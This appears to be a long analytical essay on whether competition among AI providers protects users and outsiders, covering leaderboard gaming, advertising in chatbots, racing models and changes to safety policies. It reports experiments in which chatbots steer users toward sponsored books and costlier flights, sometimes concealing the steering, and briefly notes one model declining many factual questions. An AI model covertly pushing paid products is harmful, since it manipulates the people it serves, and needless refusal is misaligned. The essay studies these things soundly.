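A provider can also rise in the ranking without making its product much better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena contests involving 243 models. It found that some providers could test several versions of a model privately, then publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

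The best of many scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a provider enters ten identical copies of a model, and luck typically moves each copy's score up or down by 15 points. The highest score will be about 23 points too high on average, or about 30 points with 27 copies.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Differences this size are within the margin of error, so a provider with many attempts can benefit from them.

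Meta tuned for votes in another way. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on Arena in April 2025 was an experimental one optimised for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked about 32nd when Arena tested it, so anyone who had chosen the model for its ranking would have received a different version from the one that ranked second.

Providers can also train on the kinds of question that Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that resembles Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Learning what real people ask is a good way to improve an assistant, but most of the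 improvement here seems to have been specific to the ranking.

Arena disputed several of the paper's figures, including its count of open models and its claim that private testing could raise a score by 100 points. The paper is inconsistent about that gain, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. According to The Decoder, Arena also said that it tries to meet every provider's requests for testing and that it ranks only the model a provider releases.

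The programmer Simon Willison replied that this missed the most important criticism, because a provider could still pick its best score and hide the others. New votes after the release would gradually correct a lucky score, but they would not remove the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's voters liked best, which might be the most flattering one.

Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a smaller provider whose models Arena also ranks. Cohere had an interest in exposing a system that favoured its larger competitors, so the paper is an example of a company scrutinising its rivals. That interest is a reason to check the figures carefully, but without it outsiders might never have learned about the private tests.

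### What happens as the leaders draw level

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (November 2026), Raman, Fang and Chen examine how rankings affect what developers build. In their mathematical model, each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding and creative writing. It tries to win as many comparisons with its rivals as possible, after accounting for the cost of that investment. Each skill has a fixed weight in the overall result.

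The model predicts that developers with similar abilities can end up building similar products, while those with different abilities may specialise. In one example, two developers compete on two equally weighted skills, and each is four times as productive as its rival in one of them. Each invests only in its own strength. But in another example, where one skill counts for 65% of the result, developers with very different abilities produce almost the same mix of skills.

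The model also predicts that providers that are behind can catch up over time if they keep investing in their weaknesses, because each further gain takes more investment than the last, as Goldstein and Salib also point out.

Arena's records up to September 2026 broadly fit this picture. From July 2024, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. For each additional 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next release typically improved by an extra 4.8 points in that category. Some developers still kept their own strengths, with Google's and Meta's models tending to be relatively good at creative writing and OpenAI's and Anthropic's having a different profile. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the rankings caused any of this.

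That is good news for users who want a choice of capable assistants with different strengths. But the model treats votes as an accurate measure of quality and leaves out flattery and gaming. If voters reward flattery, it becomes another skill for developers to invest in, and the same reasoning implies that developers whose assistants flatter less will tend to make them more flattering until they catch up.

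Stronger competition may also give providers more reason to exploit flaws in how models are ranked. Under Arena's formula, an extra 10 points raises a model's chance of beating an equally rated rival by about 1.4 percentage points, but raises its chance of beating a rival 400 points behind by only about 0.5. When several models are almost level, a lucky test result or a slightly more agreeable tone can also move a provider up several places.

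Whoever runs a ranking can change what it rewards. Raman and colleagues note that giving a skill more weight makes developers more likely to invest in it. The ranking's operator could give extra weight to questions where the user is mistaken and the better answer says so, or ask people a week later whether the advice had helped. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A provider that does this alone may fall in a ranking based on immediate votes, but it could gain if the ranking changed in these ways.

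## Whether users can see commercial influence on answers

The third premise of the case for competition is that users can recognise honest advice, at least well enough to notice when an assistant is serving someone else's interests. Users who want honest advice can't reward it otherwise. Advertising is a good test of this premise because the leading providers took opposite approaches to it in 2026 and researchers have measured how much people notice.

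An advertiser can pay to appear beside an answer or to influence the answer itself. OpenAI sells labelled advertisements that appear below ChatGPT's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no public documentation of a working system that auctions places inside the generated text. But most of the experiments test influence on the answer, so their results apply more to what advertising could become than to what ChatGPT's users see today.

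### Advertisements arrive in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. Advertising would support the company's mission by making AI more accessible. Advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalisation and would always have some way to avoid advertisements. The company would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and would put users' trust ahead of revenue.

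The first advertisements appeared on 9 February, for adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users could turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI showed no advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, and kept them away from topics such as health and politics.

*OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (Babu, 2026) reports that by late March OpenAI's advertising business had more than 600 advertisers and was bringing in money at a rate of over $100 million a year. By 31 August the rate had reached $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the company had tens of thousands of advertisers and operated the advertising service in more than 40 countries. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson,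 2026) describes a preliminary American study of 50,000 prompts by the search-marketing firm SE Ranking, in which advertisements appeared on 25% to 30% of commercial questions, about as often as in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine.

OpenAI auctions advertising space in ChatGPT, and considers both the advertiser's bid and how well the advertisement fits the conversation. The standard version of such an auction multiplies the bid by a relevance score, so a bid of $2 a click with a score of 0.9 (1.8) beats a bid of $3 with a score of 0.5 (1.5). The winner pays just enough to stay ahead, which is about $1.67 a click. Most campaigns in ChatGPT now bid for clicks or for results such as sales, so OpenAI has a financial interest in conversations that lead to a purchase, even if it keeps advertisements separate from answers.

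### Free access and clean incentives

OpenAI mainly argues that advertising pays for free access. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many of them could not or would not pay for a subscription. The company says advertising lets it offer them a faster and more capable assistant with fewer limits.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) supports part of this argument with a mathematical model of a single platform that sells several plans. In the model, advertising can fund a useful service for people who would get nothing from a subscription-only platform, but it can leave other users worse off, including those who pay to avoid advertisements.

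Suppose a customer values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and a cheaper plan, priced at $8, at $15. (These numbers are invented.) The cheaper plan would leave her $7 better off, so the platform can charge her at most $23 for the ad-free one. If advertisements reduce the cheaper plan's value to $12, it would leave her only $4 better off, and the platform can charge up to $26 for the same ad-free service.

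That price rise depends on the platform having no rivals. If another company offered a similar ad-free assistant for $23, the customer could switch. Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can be best for consumers, because it leaves enough revenue to fund the service while reducing the damage ads do to its quality.

Anthropic announced the opposite policy in *Claude is a space to think* on 4 February, five days before ChatGPT's first advertisements. It promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude would not promote products users didn't ask about.

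Anthropic argues that advertising gives an assistant incentives that can conflict with helping the user. If someone mentions that they are sleeping badly, an assistant without advertising can explore the likely causes, such as stress or habits, while one that depends on advertising also has a reason to look for something to sell. Even a separate, labelled advertisement rewards the provider for keeping people in the app, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. The company adds that on earlier ad-supported products, advertising tended to expand and the boundaries around it to blur.

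Anthropic accepts that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It could also revisit its own pledge, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it needs to do so. The pledge costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Anthropic also still has a commercial interest in some answers, such as when a user asks Claude which AI subscription to buy, because it sells one itself.

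Anthropic turned the difference into a marketing campaign. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* describes its Super Bowl commercial, in which a man asks an AI therapist how to communicate better with his mother. After some bland advice, the therapist recommends a paid dating app for meeting older women. The commercial showed a real danger, but OpenAI had promised not to sell ads inside advice, and companies that criticise a rival's product have little reason to describe it fairly.

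Other providers fall between these two positions. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes that Microsoft was already showing advertisements in its Copilot assistant. Google said in January that it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app, Fortune (2026) reported. In late March Gemini still had none, according to Search Engine Land, but Google had not ruled them out. In its search results, Google sells advertisements above and below the AI-written summaries it calls AI Overviews, and in some countries within them.

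### How far the boundaries have moved

Anthropic's prediction that advertising tends to expand already has some support. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI began accepting some health and finance advertisements in August, and that its advertising rules had changed four times since March. But accepting more kinds of advertisers does not show that advertisements now appear beside conversations about illness or debt.

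Targeting has become more precise too. In October the news site 404 Media bought advertisements in ChatGPT to see how the system worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), the site found that an advertiser can upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI said that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to target a list, and can't see who matched. Someone who sees a shop's advertisement may not guess that the shop supplied her email address, though this seems compatible with the promise to keep conversations private.

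OpenAI's promise to separate advertisements from answers appears to have held so far. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that researchers collected 3,602 advertisements from ChatGPT and found them clearly separated from the text of the answers. This confirms the part of the promise that outsiders can see, but not whether commercial interests affected the answers, which would look the same on the page either way. OpenAI also says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, but doesn't say what these would look like.

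In 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. It wrote to the main search companies again in 2013 because the distinctions had become less noticeable. People could switch search engines in seconds throughout that period, but they have little reason to switch when a label gets only slightly paler each year.

### Whether users left

There is little evidence that advertising has driven users away from ChatGPT since February 2026. OpenAI said in March that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed the advertisements, and in August that its measures of trust remained strong. It gave no figures in either statement, and users who rarely dismiss advertisements may have learned to ignore them.

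ChatGPT's share of assistant users fell below half in March, soon after the first advertisements appeared. The timing is weak evidence that the ads drove users away, because rivals were already growing and some users left over OpenAI's military contract.

Comparing ChatGPT use across countries would help show whether advertising drives people away. Advertisements reached Americans in February and 31 European countries in late August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). If advertising does drive people away, American use should have weakened relative to European use between those dates, and European use should have weakened afterwards. Researchers would need to allow for other differences, such as the launch of a popular rival in one region.

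Users who dislike advertisements can avoid them and stay with OpenAI by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages. They may also use personalisation less, which would not show up in figures on switching. Ji and colleagues cite a survey in which some people said they would be less willing to use an assistant's personalisation if it introduced advertising. An assistant with less information about its user gives worse advice, so advertising could reduce the quality of answers even if no advertiser influences them.

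### Who sees the advertisements

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, who collected the 3,602 advertisements in their audit, also studied who received them. They created 91 artificial accounts designed to resemble people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, and used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations. The accounts received roughly one advertisement for every 35 conversations. This rate is far below SE Ranking's figure, probably in part because SE Ranking asked only commercial questions.

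Accounts from poorer areas were more likely to receive advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income was associated with about 2% lower odds of seeing one. If the same relationship held across a difference of $50,000, the odds for the account from the richer area would be about 64% lower. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but they caution that the sample was too small to settle the question.

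The audit can't explain the difference in income. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated users may have held different conversations. In October, three of the four researchers returned to the subject of who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans, in an analysis for the Brookings Institution, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

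If the pattern holds for real users, the people who see the most advertisements are also the least able to pay to avoid them. Competition could help them more than OpenAI's paid plans do, because Claude and Gemini offer free versions without advertisements. But those versions have limits too, and a company that gains millions of non-paying users must eventually find the money to serve them.

### What people notice when the answer is slanted

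Everyone in these disputes can at least see that an advertisement is there. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when the assistant itself promotes products. The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book they would receive from a large Kindle catalogue. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the participants, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

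Some participants used an ordinary search page, with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to steer people towards the sponsored books. They added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to one of these versions and told the chatbot in another to hide the steering.

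Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
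| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made no clear difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Persuasion made a very large difference, and all five models were about equally good at it. None of the five versions matches what OpenAI sells, a labelled advertisement below an answer that the advertiser did not influence. The neutral chatbot comes closest, and its effect was small.

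Only 22.3% of the openly persuasive chatbot's users said they had noticed any bias, as did 14.6% of the secretive chatbot's users. These figures overstate how much people detected, because the published results imply that about 12% of the search group and 10% of the neutral chatbot's users also reported bias. The secretive chatbot sold sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance, yet its users reported bias only slightly more often than those two groups did.

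Concealing the persuasion, though, cut its gain from about 41 percentage points above chance to about 21. A company that expected no penalty for being caught would prefer the more obvious version. If rivals, journalists or regulators made getting caught harmful to the company, it might stop, but it might also switch to subtler persuasion and accept the lower sales.

With labels, more people could identify the sponsored books, but the fall in sales from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. One possible explanation is that a label shows which products are paid for, but not that the assistant's reasons for recommending them are also one-sided. Another is that many people knew the books were sponsored and still found them appealing.

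The harm done by the persuasion is hard to judge. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasive-chatbot groups and about one point in the search group. In a real market, the companies willing to pay most for a recommendation may be those with the highest profit margins, so following one could cost the user more.

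Other research also suggests that people often miss advertisements inside answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 179 participants frequently failed to notice the ads and sometimes preferred answers that did not disclose them. Two of the experiment's researchers, Tang and Shin, write in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions.

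*LLMAdBench* asks people to compare advertisements in chatbot answers on several qualities, including how naturally they fit the text and how visible they are. These two qualities may be hard to combine, because a provider that makes its advertisements less disruptive could easily make them harder to recognise without meaning to.

### A flight at twice the price

The harm is easier to measure when the sponsored product is worse than the alternative. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gently instructed 23 models to favour a sponsor, then gave them a choice between two flights, where the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time, according to a summary by the marketing company Goodie.

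Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 about half the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Because the models differed this much, a user who consulted several would have had a good chance of hearing about the cheaper flight. This result is more encouraging for competition than the book experiment, in which all the models were about equally persuasive. However, the researchers gave the models in the book experiment firmer instructions, so a model that doesn't act on a hint to favor sponsors may still follow a direct instruction to do so.

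Commercial influence on an answer might not come from the model's developer. A travel company could build an assistant on someone else's model and instruct it to favour flights that pay a commission. The developer's contract is then with the company, not the traveller. Developers competing for the company's business have some reason to offer a model that follows such instructions. They have a reason to protect the traveller only if the company worries about its reputation, or if stories about overpriced flights would embarrass the developers too.

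*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, and looked for ways ordinary users could protect themselves. The most effective was a request of about thirty tokens for the assistant to set out the options in a table. It reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-weight models, and to zero in OpenAI's. The table presumably works because it puts the two prices side by side.

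This defence is easy to use, and a consumer organisation could teach it in one sentence, but users have to think of asking, which is unlikely when so few suspect commercial influence. It was tested against a gentle hint, and a business that lost commissions could write a stronger one. A table also shows only the options that the assistant includes. Flights are unusually easy to compare, whereas figures can't show which therapist or novel would suit someone best.

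### Labels, audits and what competition can do with them

When users can see commercial influence, they can consider it when choosing between providers. Those who dislike advertisements can choose an assistant without them, and Anthropic can promote the absence of advertisements to attract these users. Users can also block advertisements. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) explains that ad blockers use public lists of rules to recognise them on sites such as ChatGPT. People can also complain, as Senator Edward Markey did in January when he wrote to OpenAI to ask how it would protect users from advertisements that exploited their emotional connection with the chatbot. Visible advertisements may not drive many users away, but those who stay know about them.

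Most of these responses are impossible when the influence is hidden. An honest provider and a dishonest one would both promise independent answers, and their answers could look equally helpful. The dishonest one could use its hidden income to make a more attractive offer, as the hotels did with their income from overpriced extras. Akerlof's buyers knew that some used cars were bad and paid less for all of them, but most participants in the book experiment had no suspicion to act on.

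A provider that discloses commercial influence may also lose customers to rivals that don't. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an AI less after it disclosed that a product they had asked about was an advertisement, because the AI seemed less neutral. A legal requirement that applied to every provider would remove that disadvantage. The results with books suggest that it should require more than the word "Sponsored". Users would learn more from a plain statement that a company had paid to change the recommendation, though the experiment with books didn't test one.

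Disclosure works only if someone can check it. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check it themselves because they can't see whether a provider has adjusted its model to favour a product. Each user sees only the answer they receive, and a single recommendation reveals almost nothing about why the model made it.

An auditor can question an assistant thousands of times, which is enough to detect small effects of payment. Suppose an assistant recommends a company's product in 20% of relevant answers, and payment raises this to 40%. An auditor would need about 80 answers with payment and 80 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If payment raises the rate only to 22%, the auditor would need about 6,500 of each. That is far more than any user would attempt, but about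 a tenth of the number of conversations in the audit of ChatGPT's advertisements.

The auditor also needs a suitable comparison. Free ChatGPT users can turn advertisements off and stay on the same plan, so an auditor could ask identical questions with advertisements on and off. If the answers favour advertisers only when advertisements are on, this suggests that advertising is influencing them. But this test would miss influence that affected everyone's answers, whatever their settings. To find that, an auditor would have to compare answers before and after a company began to pay, and only the provider and its advertisers know those dates.

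Audits should test the apps people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations from the major providers, notes that most earlier research sent questions written by researchers through APIs. A consumer app may add instructions, search results and personal history that such tests leave out. The paper also mentions attempts by outsiders to influence AI recommendations, for example by writing web pages designed for models to pick up. A biased answer therefore doesn't prove that the provider took money, because the answer may be passing on an outsider's advertising.

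The most useful audits of commercial influence would combine outside tests with access to a provider's instructions, training rewards and advertising contracts. Providers are unlikely to show these to a rival, and a company that pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. A regulator could require providers to give independent auditors access, and publish comparable results for each assistant. Customers could then switch assistants because of influence they would not have noticed themselves.

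## Whether rivalry protects people who are not customers

AI can harm people who have never used it. A criminal might use a model to attack a hospital's computers, or a model might do serious damage that nobody intended. These victims aren't customers, so they can't respond by canceling a subscription. The case for competition assumes, as its fourth premise, that bad conduct harms the customers themselves, and that is false here. Competition could still protect these people if enough customers cared how a provider treats strangers, or if providers tried to outdo each other's safeguards. It could also make things worse, because a provider that stops to run more safety tests gives its rivals time to get ahead.

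### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pessimistic view. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins however careful it is, but when µ is small, a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions.

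The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the *enmity* between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its level to 0.79 becomes about one percentage point more likely to win, and a win is worth about 0.8, so it gains about 0.008. Its AI also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so the team loses about 0.005. Both teams therefore have a reason to cut safety.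 The gain and loss are equal only at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the expected loss from the same cut is 0.002. The teams keep cutting until the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, when capabilities are unknown, the equilibrium safety level for n teams is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

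The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity (e = 1), capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

Public information makes the race more dangerous because the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. With full enmity, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. The closest races are therefore the most dangerous. Customers gain when the best AI models are nearly level, as they increasingly are in Arena's rankings, but in this model of the race everyone else is less safe.

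Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model has a single race with one winner, whereas AI providers release new systems every few months and can lose customers or face lawsuits after a smaller failure. It also assumes that caution always slows a team down. That is false for some safety work, since making a system follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, and Rinehart argues that competition has rewarded this work. The assumption is more realistic for precautions that mainly protect outsiders, such as refusing a customer's request or delaying a release.

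### Frameworks that spread from company to company

Anthropic hoped to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explains that its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was meant to encourage others to adopt similar policies, which might then become industry standards or the basis for laws.

OpenAI's framework appeared three months later, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's followed in May 2024. All three policies link levels of capability to levels of protection, which suggests copying. Anthropic also says that some companies have since introduced bioweapons filters similar to the ones it uses.

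Governments were also pressing companies to publish their plans. Britain asked the leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce such frameworks. Imitation and official pressure probably both played a part. There is much less evidence that customer demand did, since few people choose an assistant based on its policy on biological weapons.

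Law now has a larger role, and a company can't abandon a legal requirement when a rival pulls ahead, as it can a voluntary policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Voluntary frameworks may therefore have helped people who aren't customers most by showing legislators what companies could realistically do.

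### Testing by a rival and by outsiders

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

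OpenAI and Anthropic each had a commercial reason to look hard for faults in the other's models, but the tests depended on cooperation. Each company gave the other access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, which a hostile competitor could not have obtained. They did so despite a dispute that summer, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. No law required the tests. They covered models that were already on sale, so they came too late to delay a release.

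The use of outside evaluators is a clearer case of imitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the industry to slow down. He also asked developers to let outside teams into their offices to check their safety work, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Within about a day, Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

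Both companies acted on the promise. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

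The speed of Altman's reply suggests that Anthropic's promise influenced OpenAI, or at least made it awkward to refuse. But Altman also said that slowing development had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, so the company may already have been considering something similar. Whatever the motive, the evaluators could help with a problem that competition alone handles badly, which is that outsiders can't easily tell a careful provider from a careless one. METR now has people at both companies, but the arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end them when it has the most to hide.

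### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Providers also lower their safety standards to match competitors, or at least reserve the right to. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements.

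The clause set four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

If every developer followed the same four conditions, the clause would do little damage, because no developer could let its safeguards fall below the others'. But a developer that follows no such conditions could release a model with almost no safeguards, and the rest could then relax theirs to a level only slightly better.

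The same update removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as limits on political campaigning. The removal may matter to voters who never use ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not give competition as the reason, so the change is not good evidence of a race.

Anthropic's policy changed more fundamentally. The first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. One executive's reason, quoted by Semafor, was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

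The company gave three further reasons in its announcement. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, because the science of testing was not good enough. Governments had been slow to act on safety. The company also thought that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest standard of security for a model's parameters was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

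The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
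|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it has such a model, or soon will, and that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

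The third promise makes the race to the top company policy. The first two are likely to apply less often as competition gets stronger. A company whose rivals are a few months behind will rarely have clear evidence of a long lead, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but that commitment is weaker than the original.

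Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Whether the argument is right depends partly on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one strict provider may prevent little. Accidents are different, because each developer adds its own risk. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be 9.6%, falling to 7.8% if one of them stopped. The pause would do net harm only if it made the other four more dangerous, or if the world lost enough of the careful company's safety research. Both are possible, but Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in believing them.

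Critics also worry about whether AI companies' safety promises can be trusted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Even if he is right about the policy, the change makes it harder for rivals to trust the next promise, and a race to the top requires some of that trust.

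OpenAI slowed down on its own in 2026. It paused some training of its most advanced models, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

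The pause shows that a provider in a close race will sometimes accept a delay and a considerable cost. But it came after an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI has since released Astra. The pause is weaker evidence of how long a provider would wait if the danger were less visible or the delay had no obvious end.

### Customers who left over a military contract

The public reaction to one contract gives some idea of how far customers will act on behalf of other people. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, in effect replacing Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. People deleted ChatGPT in response, though most of them had little reason to expect the deal would make the answers they got worse.

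Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on the Saturday than the day before. From then until 3 March, they averaged three times the daily rate of the previous 30 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on the Saturday, and that Claude became the most popular iPhone app. American downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

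A large percentage increase in deletions can still involve few people. If 0.1% of users normally delete the app each day (an invented figure), tripling that rate for four days would remove an extra 0.8% of users. ChatGPT had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide despite the backlash, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*.

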